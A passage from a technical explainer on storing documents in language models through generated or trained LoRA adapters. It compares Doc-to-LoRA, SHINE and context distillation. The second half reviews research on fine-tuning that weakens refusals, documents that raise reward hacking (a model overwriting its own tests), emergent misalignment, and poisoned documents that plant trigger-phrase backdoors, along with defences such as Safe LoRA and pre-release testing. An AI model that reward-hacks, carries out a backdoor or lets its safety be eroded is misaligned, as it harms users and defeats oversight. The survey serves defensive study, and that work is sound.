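The training set had about 3.2 million short texts, mostly educational web pages. They averaged 277 tokens, and none exceeded 2,344. Gemma-3-12B wrote ten questions about each web page, and Gemma-2-2B answered them with the page in its prompt. The full set contained 101 million combinations of a text, a question and an answer. Training took about five days on eight H200 GPUs, and a different base model needs a new hypernetwork.

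### Doc-to-LoRA's speed and accuracy

On 100 short passages, Doc-to-LoRA generated an adapter in 0.09 seconds on average and reached 87% of the score that the model got with the passage in its prompt. Context distillation with 100 generated questions per passage took over ten minutes and reached 65% of that score.

On larger tests, Charakorn and colleagues gave distillation only 20 or 25 generated questions per document. These are the scores for Gemma-2-2B, again as percentages of the score with the text in the prompt:

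| Documents | Doc-to-LoRA | Context distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Short passages (SQuAD) | 81.4 | 68.9 |
| Passages that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 65.5 | 50.4 |
| Background passages to apply to a new situation (ROPES) | 90.6 | 77.6 |
| Sets of encyclopedia articles (2WikiMultihopQA) | 85.7 | 74.5 |
| Long documents of various kinds (MultiFieldQA) | 48.1 | 52.8 |
| Research papers (QASPER) | 53.4 | 48.0 |

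Doc-to-LoRA also needed much less memory than distillation. On the encyclopedia articles, distillation took about 60 gigabytes of extra GPU memory, while generating an adapter took 11.5 gigabytes, or 3.8 if the hypernetwork worked through the layers one at a time.

The comparison doesn't show that generated adapters beat well-trained ones, because distillation had so few questions to learn from. Charakorn and colleagues expect that distillation would overtake Doc-to-LoRA with hundreds or thousands of questions, but would take much longer. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues used a large training set, and their trained adapters reached 89% of the prompt's score on research papers. The gap between 89% and 53% is wide, but it is only a rough indication because they used a larger model and other settings.

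The choice of base model matters too. With Mistral-7B, neither Doc-to-LoRA nor distillation did much better on long documents than the model did with no document. Charakorn and colleagues could not explain this.

They got their most striking result by hiding a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" in a long filler text and asking the model for the number. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy dropped sharply on texts longer than its context window of about 8,000 tokens. With an adapter generated from the text, it gave the number almost every time for texts of up to 40,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the model would need more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory to process the text in its prompt, compared with under 50 megabytes for the adapter.

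However, that test is a poor guide to how a hypernetwork would handle a manual. Charakorn and colleagues trained a separate, simpler hypernetwork for it and used the same question in training and testing, so the hypernetwork only had to learn to pick out four digits and ignore everything else. A customer could ask about any of the thousands of facts in a manual, and the hypernetwork has to produce the adapter before anyone asks.

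### SHINE

*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses two limits of Doc-to-LoRA. First, Doc-to-LoRA generates each part of the adapter from a vector of only 512 numbers. Second, it generates each layer's adapter from the activations entering that layer, without using anything from deeper layers, whereas in ordinary training the update to an early layer depends on all the layers after it.

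SHINE appends 148 learned memory tokens to the document and runs the text through the base model, which has an extra LoRA adapter for this step. At every layer, the activations of the memory tokens collect information from the document. SHINE uses enough memory tokens for these activations to contain at least as many numbers as the adapter it has to produce. A small transformer then exchanges information between the memory tokens and between the layers, in both directions, and SHINE cuts the transformer's output into the matrices $A$ and $B$. The generated adapter has rank 8, like Doc-to-LoRA's, but covers all the large matrices in every layer.

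Training began with six billion tokens of ordinary text. The model had to reproduce each text from the adapter alone, sometimes when SHINE had been given only the first 70% to 90% of it. Training on questions and answers followed. The table gives word-overlap scores out of 100, with Qwen3-8B as SHINE's base model:

| Test | No text | Generative Adapter | SHINE | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
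| SQuAD | 22.0 | 70.3 | 63.6 | 86.8 |
| SQuAD with unrelated passages added, about 2,000 tokens | 22.0 | 39.9 | 37.5 | 84.9 |
| HotpotQA | 26.9 | 40.8 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| MuSiQue | 11.8 | 19.4 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.8 | 32.9 | 60.2 | 48.7 |

SHINE clearly beat Generative Adapter on the last three tests, which require the model to combine facts. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it even beat the base model with the text in its prompt, though part of that lead may come from how the answers were worded, since SHINE had trained on short reference answers and the base model had not. Generative Adapter was better on simple questions about one passage.

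SHINE took 0.3 seconds to generate an adapter, while fine-tuning an adapter of the same rank took 29 seconds and gave worse answers. But the fine-tuned adapter was trained on only five conversations per text, so it was an even weaker baseline than the one used for Doc-to-LoRA. Liu and colleagues also list a higher score for SHINE (63.6) than for SEAL (58.2), but the two scores aren't comparable, because the model without any text scores 22.0 in SHINE's tests and 32.7 in the figures for SEAL.

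Long documents remain a problem. The standard version handles up to 1,150 tokens. A version for longer texts processes them in pieces, using what it extracted from earlier pieces to process each new one. On five sets of questions about long documents, it recovered 16% to 34% of the performance gap between having no text and having the full text in the prompt.

### Mixed-up facts and distractors

MidBrain makes a memory system for AI agents that inserts stored notes about a user into the prompt. The company wanted to know whether Doc-to-LoRA adapters could replace those notes, and *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis* (Derehag, 2026) reports mostly discouraging results.

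With one short passage, Gemma-2-2B scored 75.5 using the generated adapter and 87.3 using the text. Derehag examined the adapter's errors on questions the model answered correctly with the text. In a set of 65 such errors, 46% of the wrong answers were the right answer to another question about the same passage. Only 10% of the base model's wrong answers were like this when it had no document. A customer who asks how often to replace the KP-40's seal in hot liquid might therefore get 8,000 hours, the figure for cooler liquids. Such errors are hard to spot because the number is in the manual.

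The hypernetwork seems to have captured the missing answers. A simple classifier that Derehag trained on the hypernetwork's eight vectors per layer ranked the words of the correct answer almost as high for questions the model got wrong as for those it got right. The facts may still have been lost when the output stage turned the vectors into an adapter. But together with the mix-ups, the classifier's result suggests that the adapter often contains the fact but doesn't reliably link it to its question.

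Scores fell slightly, to between 72.7 and 74.2, when the hypernetwork was given the question before it generated the adapter. Derehag also tried a short round of ordinary training on each passage. Answers covered by the training questions became almost as accurate as with the text in the prompt, but answers the questions had missed became less accurate than with the generated adapter. A company that writes too few training questions might therefore do better with a generated adapter.

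The larger problem appears with several documents. Doc-to-LoRA adds up the adapters of all the documents supplied, at full strength. This suits chunks of one text, which is what the hypernetwork trained on. To test it on separate documents, Derehag attached the adapter for the passage with the answer together with adapters for unrelated passages, called distractors. The Gemma scores measure word overlap, and the Qwen scores are the percentage of replies that contain the reference answer:

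| Passages | Gemma-2-2B, adapters | Gemma-2-2B, text in the prompt | Qwen3-4B, adapters | Qwen3-4B, text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5 | 87.3 | 68.3 | 88.0 |
| 2 | 61.8 | 86.3 | 48.4 | 87.7 |
| 4 | 44.5 | 85.8 | 32.1 | 88.3 |
| 8 | 20.0 | 84.9 | 6.9 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 82.5 | 0.0 | 89.4 |

With 16 passages, dividing each adapter by the square root of the number of passages raised Gemma's score to only 22.9. Trained adapters also lost most of their benefit when Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues merged them, so the weakness is not limited to hypernetworks.

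Derehag then looked for where in the network the harm occurs. With eight passages, switching off the distractors from layer 8 of Gemma's 26 layers onward gave a score of 61.1, compared with about 74 for the right adapter alone. Switching them off only once the model began to write its answer gave 31.3. With 16 passages, switching them off from layer 8 onward gave only 11.1, because most of the harm had already occurred in the first eight layers. Software that chooses between the KP-40 and KP-50 adapters should therefore do so before the model processes the question. Derehag also trained small networks to pick out the useful adapter inside the model, but none did so reliably.

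The test on MidBrain's own task went better. Qwen3-4B correctly answered 39.0% of multiple-choice questions about users' preferences with the stored notes in its prompt, and 39.1% when one adapter replaced them. Separate adapters for each note, added at full strength, lowered the score to 27.4%. But the prompt also included excerpts from past conversations, and the model scored 37.6% with those alone, so the notes contributed very little in either form. Replacing them with an adapter shortened the prompt by only 14%. In a separate speed test with four passages per user, adapters were about 20% slower than text for one user at a time, but faster for 16 users at once.

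### The override gap

Generated adapters are also unreliable when a document contradicts the base model. *The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) tested Doc-to-LoRA on documents with invented corrections, such as a new capital for the United Kingdom. Gemma-2-2B with a generated adapter correctly answered 96.7% of questions about entirely new facts. When the document changed an existing fact, the model gave the document's answer to 57.8% of questions about lesser-known facts and 46.4% of questions about very well-known ones.

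Their explanation uses logits, the scores that a model gives each possible token before it converts them into probabilities. Let $\ell_0$ be a logit from the base model and $\ell$ the logit with the adapter attached. They define two margins:

$$\Delta_{\text{prior}}=\ell_0(y_{\text{old}})-\ell_0(y_{\text{new}})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{adapter}}=\big[\ell(y_{\text{new}})-\ell_0(y_{\text{new}})\big]-\big[\ell(y_{\text{old}})-\ell_0(y_{\text{old}})\big]$$

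The prior margin is how strongly the base model prefers the old answer, and the adapter margin is how far the adapter shifts that preference towards the new one. The model gives the new answer when $\Delta_{\text{adapter}}>\Delta_{\text{prior}}$.

Suppose the company shortens the seal interval of the older KP-30 from 8,000 to 6,000 hours. The base model knows the KP-30 from public manuals and gives 8,000 a logit of 12 and 6,000 a logit of 9, so the prior margin is 3. The adapter lowers the logit for 8,000 to 11.5 and raises the logit for 6,000 to 12.5. The adapter's margin is 0.5 + 3.5 = 4, which exceeds the prior margin, so 6,000 now has the higher logit.

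Cheng and colleagues argue that the prior margin grows with how often a fact appeared in pre-training, while the adapter margin doesn't grow to match, because nothing in the hypernetwork's training measures how strongly the base model prefers the old answer. The next table keeps the adapter margin at 4 and then multiplies it by 1.75. The margins are invented, and the percentages are the probability of the new answer if only the two answers are possible:

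| Fact that the document changes | Prior margin | Adapter margin 4 | Adapter margin 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The KP-30's seal interval | 3 | 73% | 98% |
| The city of a large company's head office | 6 | 12% | 73% |
| The chemical formula of water | 9 | 0.7% | 12% |

Selective Layer Boosting, a remedy based on the same arithmetic, finds the quarter of the layers where the generated adapter is largest and multiplies its $A$ matrices there by 1.75. A second version, Conflict-Aware Internalization, first runs the question through the base model without the adapter. If the base model gives an answer instead of a phrase such as "I don't know", the method boosts a third of the layers by a factor of 2. On the best-known facts, Selective Layer Boosting raised accuracy from 46.4% to 60.9%, and Conflict-Aware Internalization raised it to 71.0%. Accuracy on new facts hardly changed.

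Boosting worked, which is good evidence that the adapter's strength is part of the problem. Accuracy also fell from 68% on the quarter of questions with the weakest prior to 16% on the quarter with the strongest. On Mistral-7B, though, accuracy stayed between 55% and 59% until the group with the strongest prior, which had only 16 questions.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. When Cheng and colleagues measured the adapter margin, its standard deviation was 1.6 times its mean, so it is far from constant. They now claim only that it doesn't depend on the prior margin. They also present as their strongest evidence that the inequality predicted the outcome of all 194 conflict questions. But subtracting one definition from the other gives

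$$\Delta_{\text{adapter}}-\Delta_{\text{prior}}=\ell(y_{\text{new}})-\ell(y_{\text{old}}),$$

so the prediction amounts to saying that the model prefers whichever answer has the higher logit. A perfect match is almost guaranteed.

Boosting can damage answers to unrelated questions. On a test of common misconceptions, the conflict-aware version lowered Gemma's accuracy from 31.5% to 20.2%. Using the adapter only when the question shares a word with the document brought accuracy back to 31.2%.

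Putting the document in the prompt works better where the company can do so. On the better-known facts, Gemma followed the document 76.9% of the time with the conflict-aware adapter. With the document in the prompt instead, it did so 63.8% of the time, or 99.2% when the prompt also said to trust the document. Mistral-7B followed the document in its prompt 98.3% of the time without that instruction. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-based Continual Learning* (2026) similarly reports that models mostly follow the prompt when it conflicts with a generated adapter and the base model. For an urgent correction to a service interval, the pump company should therefore put the corrected text in the prompt, even if it also generates a new adapter. The same paper reports that models could not reliably combine facts from the three sources, so a question that needs one fact from the adapter and another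 from the prompt is still risky.

### When to generate and when to train

Generated adapters suit a short document that someone needs only briefly. For example, a customer might upload a two-page inspection report and ask a dozen questions about it. Training an adapter for that report would take too long, and a generated one leaves the prompt free for the conversation. However, if the report fits easily in the prompt, putting it there will usually give better answers, so a generated adapter makes most sense on a device with little memory or a server with many simultaneous users.

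For the manuals themselves, the company has time to write thousands of questions and test the result, so a trained adapter should give more accurate answers. Building a hypernetwork also takes a lot of computing time. Training Doc-to-LoRA for a model with two billion parameters took 960 GPU-hours, enough to distill about 240 manuals at the four GPU-hours each that Eyuboglu and colleagues needed. A company can avoid this training by using one of Sakana AI's released hypernetworks, but it then has to use the small base model that the hypernetwork was made for.

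Charakorn and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by generating an adapter and then training it further by distillation, but they have not tested this. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) explores training a hypernetwork to output one fixed adapter for a large collection of facts known in advance. This approach gives up instant updates in order to store more facts.

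Generating adapters instantly also leaves almost no time for review. A system that generates an adapter during a conversation may use it before anyone has checked the document or the answers, whereas a company that trains for an hour can hold the adapter back until it passes a test. Even a test of 100 questions would take far longer than generating the adapter.

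## Does learning documents change the model's behaviour and safety?

Training a model on documents can change how it behaves on subjects that the documents never mention. Harmless documents can weaken the safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Documents that contain or describe bad behaviour can make the model behave that way more often, and someone can plant a document to cause harm. In tests with harmless training data, LoRA has had effects ranging from substantially reducing refusals to clearly increasing them, so the pump company can't predict the effect and has to test its own adapter.

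### Harmless data and refusals

Adapters that each held one document did not change the base model's scores in the tests of general skills, but those tests included no harmful requests. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a blog post from an AI governance group, points out that safety training is stored in the same weights as a model's other abilities, with no separation between them. LoRA freezes those weights, but the adapter adds corrections to the same layers' outputs, so it can still change whether the model refuses a request.

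Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that harmless data can have this effect. They fine-tuned two models for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories such as malware and fraud, and had GPT-4 score every reply from 1 to 5. These are the percentages of replies that got the worst score:

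| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

The researchers trained all of Llama's weights. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, but more passes over the data did not always. The researchers suggest that the models either forgot their safety training or became less inclined to refuse because training on the new data rewarded only helpfulness.

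The pump company's training data is one-sided in the same way, since every question in it is answered immediately and none is refused. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites later work which found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. If so, an adapter that has learned to start every reply with the answer may change the tokens that a refusal depends on.

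### Measurements with LoRA

A broader and more recent test found mostly smaller effects. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained LoRA adapters of rank 16 and 64 for four models on five harmless datasets. They then gave each model 1,840 harmful prompts and counted the harmful replies with Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta. Four of the datasets have answers that a program can check. For those, the table gives the percentage of harmful replies from the adapter that did best on its own task:

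| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Most of the increases are under three points, and three of the four datasets made Qwen3-4B safer. The two large increases, both for multiple-choice questions, seem to be largely measurement error. Models that had learned to answer with a single letter often did the same for harmful requests, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

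Document adapters could cause the same error. Figuerola Hurtado got the best recall by cutting training answers to one to six words, and an adapter trained that way might answer a harmful request with a part number. A classifier could then report a safety problem when the model has only stopped writing proper replies.

Harmful replies generally became more common in the first one or two passes over the data and less common later. Vishnubhotla and colleagues could not explain why. Following the advice to stop training early protects the model's knowledge of other facts but may leave the model at its least safe point. The result also depended on the test prompts. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

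Other tests with LoRA disagree about the direction of the effect:

- *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage to refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. After training on medical questions, the model complied with 33% to 38% of the harmful prompts in three benchmarks. After training on general instructions, it complied with 34.5% to 39.5%.
- *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an improvement. Ordinary LoRA training on harmless data raised the refusal rate of a Llama model with three billion parameters from 82% to 95%.

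Part of the difference may come from how the base model got its safety training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared models that learned safety only at the end of training with models that also learned it during pre-training. Fine-tuning on school mathematics nearly quadrupled the rate at which the first group complied with harmful prompts, but barely raised the second group's rate. If the pump company can choose between base models, it could fine-tune each one on a small sample of its data and compare how often they refuse harmful prompts.

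There is little evidence on how LoRA rank affects safety. *SPQR* (2025) found that safety fell further as the rank rose from 4 to 8 to 16, but it tested text-to-image models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues mostly averaged their results over ranks. Document adapters often have a rank of 64 or more, so the company shouldn't assume that LoRA's low rank will preserve the model's refusals.

None of these experiments tested refusals in a model that had learned a document collection. The closest ones trained models on medical and science questions, which teaches them to answer exam questions, not to recall a particular set of texts. Learning a few manuals may take much less training than these datasets, which would limit the damage, but repeating each fact many times could increase it.

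### Documents about how AI systems behave

Claims about AI systems in training documents can also influence a model. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes.

Researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one in which Anthropic's model Claude often engages in reward hacking and one in which it never does. The documents discussed this behaviour but contained no examples of it. The researchers trained several base models on each set, then gave them office tasks, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone with known faults, that offered an easy way to cheat.

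In the largest model of one series, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of replies with the first set and fell to 3.5% with the second. In a separate model called Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. Both sets used terms related to reward hacking about equally often, so exposure to the subject doesn't explain the opposite results. But one of the larger models showed no increase with the first set, and one small model showed no decrease with the second.

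The most serious behaviour, trying to overwrite the tests for its own code, remained rare. After some light further training, the Haiku model that had read about reward hacking did this in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model that had read neither set. More realistic safety training then almost entirely removed this behaviour, though small increases in milder forms of reward hacking remained.

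The pump company trains on its documents after the safety training instead of before it, so no later training would correct their effect. On the other hand, Anthropic's models had no safety training when they learned the documents, which may have made them easier to influence. The experiment also used far more text, with most of the change occurring within the first 59 million tokens, nearly a thousand times the length of a 60,000-token manual. Hu and colleagues at Anthropic describe the work as preliminary.

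Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, mixed such documents into a much larger collection. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, about 1% of which described AI systems behaving well or badly in difficult situations. They then gave the models a choice between a good and a bad action. These are the percentages of bad choices:

| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | New situations |
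|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9 | 6 |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and the effect of the bad ones did not carry over to new situations. After the same safety training, and when prompted to behave well, the model that had learned from good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

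Training on a newspaper archive or a library of science fiction could influence a model in this way, but training on pump manuals is unlikely to, because they don't discuss AI systems. A company could add descriptions of how its assistant should behave to the training documents. However, Tice and colleagues added billions of tokens of such descriptions, so their results don't show whether a few pages would help when training an adapter.

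### Emergent misalignment

Some documents contain bad behaviour, such as an old email that gives a customer reckless advice. Training on a narrow set of bad answers can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained a model to write insecure code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a model can endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny. Rao and colleagues note that matched control datasets did not have this effect. Turner and colleagues then produced emergent misalignment with a LoRA adapter of rank 1, so using a small adapter does not protect against it.

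*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies across questions. They tried several learning schedules, but none kept the model better aligned while learning the training data equally well.

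Rao and colleagues reproduced the effect on Qwen2.5-14B with adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, but they question how robust it is. They trained the model on bad financial advice, then sound advice, then bad advice again. At regular intervals during training, they asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each and counted the answers that were coherent but clearly misaligned.

Training on about 40 examples of sound advice at first seemed to reverse the model's misalignment and make it resist the second round of bad advice. But the sound answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. A superficial feature such as answer length can therefore change the result, so generalising from any one dataset is risky.

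Askin and colleagues studied which questions the bad behaviour spreads to. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising a text and summarising it) and wrote good and bad answers for each of the 12 combinations. They then trained a separate LoRA adapter on each set of bad answers. The bad behaviour spread more to questions with the same task than to questions on the same subject. For example, training on bad medical advice readily led to bad financial advice, but less readily to bad summaries. Open questions that left room for a plausible harmful answer produced more misalignment than narrow ones.

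This suggests a risk in how companies prepare documents for training. Suppose the pump company's archive includes old emails telling customers to ignore a leaking seal. If the question generator turns them into questions with "ignore it" as the answer, the model learns to give bad advice in the same format it uses with customers. The generator could instead produce questions about what the old emails recommended, though these experiments don't show whether that would prevent the effect.

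All the datasets in these experiments were uniform, and every answer in the harmful set was bad in the same way. In a mixed archive, good answers would counteract the bad ones. Askin and colleagues found that training on good answers from almost any of their 12 combinations removed most of the misalignment. However, they trained on the good answers after the bad ones, so training on a mixture could have a different effect.

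The risk of emergent misalignment is probably small for a set of reviewed manuals. It is greater for support emails or forum posts, especially if the company trains a separate adapter on each document. An adapter trained only on a thread of reckless advice gets none of the sound advice in the rest of the archive, and the software uses that adapter whenever it picks the thread for a question.

Context distillation trains the adapter on a teacher model's output, so the adapter may also learn the teacher's behaviour. Askin and colleagues found that a student model can inherit a misaligned teacher's behaviour even when the training prompts are harmless, and that distillation from a well-behaved teacher restored good behaviour. In context distillation the teacher is the base model itself, so if that model is well behaved, distillation should help keep the adapted model well behaved. But if a document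 in the teacher's prompt makes it behave badly, the adapter would learn that behaviour too.

### Planted documents

An attacker could add a document to the collection, for example by posting it on a customer forum that the company also trains on. The document might state a false service interval for the KP-40, or it might plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt.

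A few hundred malicious documents can plant a backdoor in a model even when the rest of the training text is very large. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

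When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The models still behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary use would not have revealed the attack.

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour learned during pre-training, so it isn't a safe limit for document adapters. More complex behaviours might need more documents. The question generator might write dozens of training examples from one planted document, which would multiply that document's influence, or it might drop the trigger phrase when it rewrites the text. These experiments tested neither possibility.

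A planted document also does harm for longer in an adapter than in a searchable store. In a store, it can affect only the questions for which the search returns it, and it stops affecting new answers once an employee deletes it. Oxford AIGI contrasts this with knowledge stored in weights, which nobody yet knows how to remove reliably. Deleting the file from the pump company's archive would not change the trained adapter, where the document's effect would be spread across the same weights that store what the adapter learned from the genuine manuals.

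When Souly and colleagues continued training some models on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoors weakened only gradually, at rates that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. A company that updates the same adapter every month therefore can't rely on later manuals to remove a backdoor. If it hasn't merged the adapter into the model, it can detach the adapter immediately and train a new one without the poisoned document.

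### Screening and safety examples

The company can screen documents before training on them. Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 100 explicitly harmful answers, and each tool flagged only 17% to 27%. GPT-4, given a written policy, flagged all 100. A strong language model therefore screens better, but it has to read every document, which costs money and may be a problem if the documents are confidential.

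Screening documents for harmful content does not prevent harmless data from weakening a model's refusals. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that such data can still change the weights in ways that damage safety training. A content filter would also pass a false service interval, because the number does not look harmful. To catch the error, someone has to check the document's source and compare it with the official manual.

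Another remedy is to mix in examples in which the model refuses harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca, measuring the percentage of replies with the worst score:

| Added safety examples | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8 |
| 250 | 21.8 |
| 500 | 19.7 |
| 1,000 | 22.1 |

The unmodified model had scored 5.5, so even the best mixture undid less than half the damage. Doubling the examples from 500 to 1,000 brought no further gain. A few hundred examples add little training time.

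Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the loss of refusals as a form of forgetting and tested remedies from that field. Dark Experience Replay worked best. It stores harmful requests with their refusals, along with the logits that the model gave before fine-tuning, and trains on

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)}\left[\lVert f_\theta(x)-z\rVert^2\right]$$

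- $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new training data.
- $x$ is a stored harmful request with its refusal, and $z$ is the list of stored logits for it.
- $f_\theta(x)$ gives the model's logits for the same text during fine-tuning.
- $\lambda$ sets how strongly the old behaviour counts.

The stored logits contain more information than the text of a refusal, for the same reason that distillation teaches more than next-token prediction. Alssum and colleagues tested the method on three tasks (mathematics, sentiment classification and code) and three model families. It left models less likely to comply with harmful requests than ordinary fine-tuning, weight penalties or merging did, and it preserved performance on the new tasks. The pump company could compute the logits by running its stored requests through the base model with the adapter detached. The main extra work is collecting good safety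 examples and processing them again during every training run.

### Constraining the update

Safe LoRA, introduced by Hsu and colleagues in 2024, changes the adapter after training and needs no safety examples. It compares the weights of a safety-trained model with those of the same model before that training, and treats the difference as the directions that matter for safety. For each matrix, it then checks how much of the LoRA correction lies along those directions:

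$$\Delta W'=\begin{cases}P\,\Delta W & \text{if }\cos(\Delta W,\,P\,\Delta W)<\tau\\[2pt] \Delta W & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

- $\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ is the correction that the adapter learned.
- $P\,\Delta W$ is the part of it that lies along the safety directions.
- $\tau$ is a threshold that the engineer picks.

If a correction has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the safety direction is (1, 0), the projected correction is (3, 0), and its cosine with the original is 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 leaves the correction unchanged, but a threshold of 0.7 replaces it with (3, 0), removing whatever the 4 contributed. In a document adapter, the removed component could be part of the link between the KP-40 and its seal.

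Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured this trade-off for two versions of Safe LoRA, one chosen for accuracy and one for safety. The first number in each cell is accuracy on the task, and the second is the percentage of harmful replies:

| Model and training data | LoRA | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
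| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 | 71.0 / 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

In mathematics, the most accurate version reduced harmful replies with little or no loss of accuracy. In science, it made both models less accurate and less safe. Safe LoRA also requires the weights from before and after safety training, so it works only with models whose developers release both. The study did not measure recall of facts, so the company would have to test that before relying on the method.

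*SaLoRA* (2025) introduced a related method that constrains the LoRA update to keep the model's internal response to harmful prompts stable. It calculates the constraint from a set of harmful prompts and safe replies. In the tests from *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, the refusal rate after harmless training was 99% with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA. SaLoRA gave little protection when 5% of the training examples were explicitly harmful. Models then complied with 84% to 88% of harmful requests, compared with 94% to 96% for ordinary LoRA, so screening the training data is still needed. *RefusalGuard* describes another constrained method that preserves refusals better than ordinary LoRA but is slightly less accurate on the new task.

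Other methods repair the model after fine-tuning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) trains a separate LoRA adapter only on refusals and reports better safety with little effect on general performance. If the pump company combined this adapter with a document adapter, it would need to check that the model still recalls the documents, since merged adapters can interfere with each other. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes transferring refusal behaviour from the base model back into the fine-tuned weights.

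*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested two ways of reducing emergent misalignment by adjusting the model's internal state towards honesty while it writes. One lowered the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2%, and the other lowered it to 20.8%.

### Retesting before release

Because every remedy has mixed or partial results, the company needs to test each new adapter before customers use it. It can run the same prompts with and without the adapter to see what the adapter changed. The prompts should come from more than one set of harmful requests, since different sets gave opposite results for the same model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend measuring whether the replies are coherent, so that a stray letter or part number doesn't count as a safety failure.

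A test of refusals alone would probably miss emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of it on a standard set of harmful requests, because misaligned models changed little in how they answered those and mostly gave harmful answers to harmless questions. The company therefore also needs to ask open questions about everyday subjects, such as what to do about a leaking pump on a Friday evening, and have a person or judge model read the answers. Rao and colleagues used only 400 answers per adapter version, so this costs little compared with the training. The test should also include harmless questions that sound dangerous, because added safety examples could make the model refuse them.

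None of this reliably detects a backdoor. Qi and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model with a backdoor, and it gave harmful replies to 4.2% of ordinary test prompts and to 63.3% of prompts that included the trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would see only the 4.2% rate. To protect itself against planted documents, the pump company depends mainly on controlling who can add text to the training collection and on knowing which documents went into each adapter.

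## Can the stored material leak, and can it be removed?

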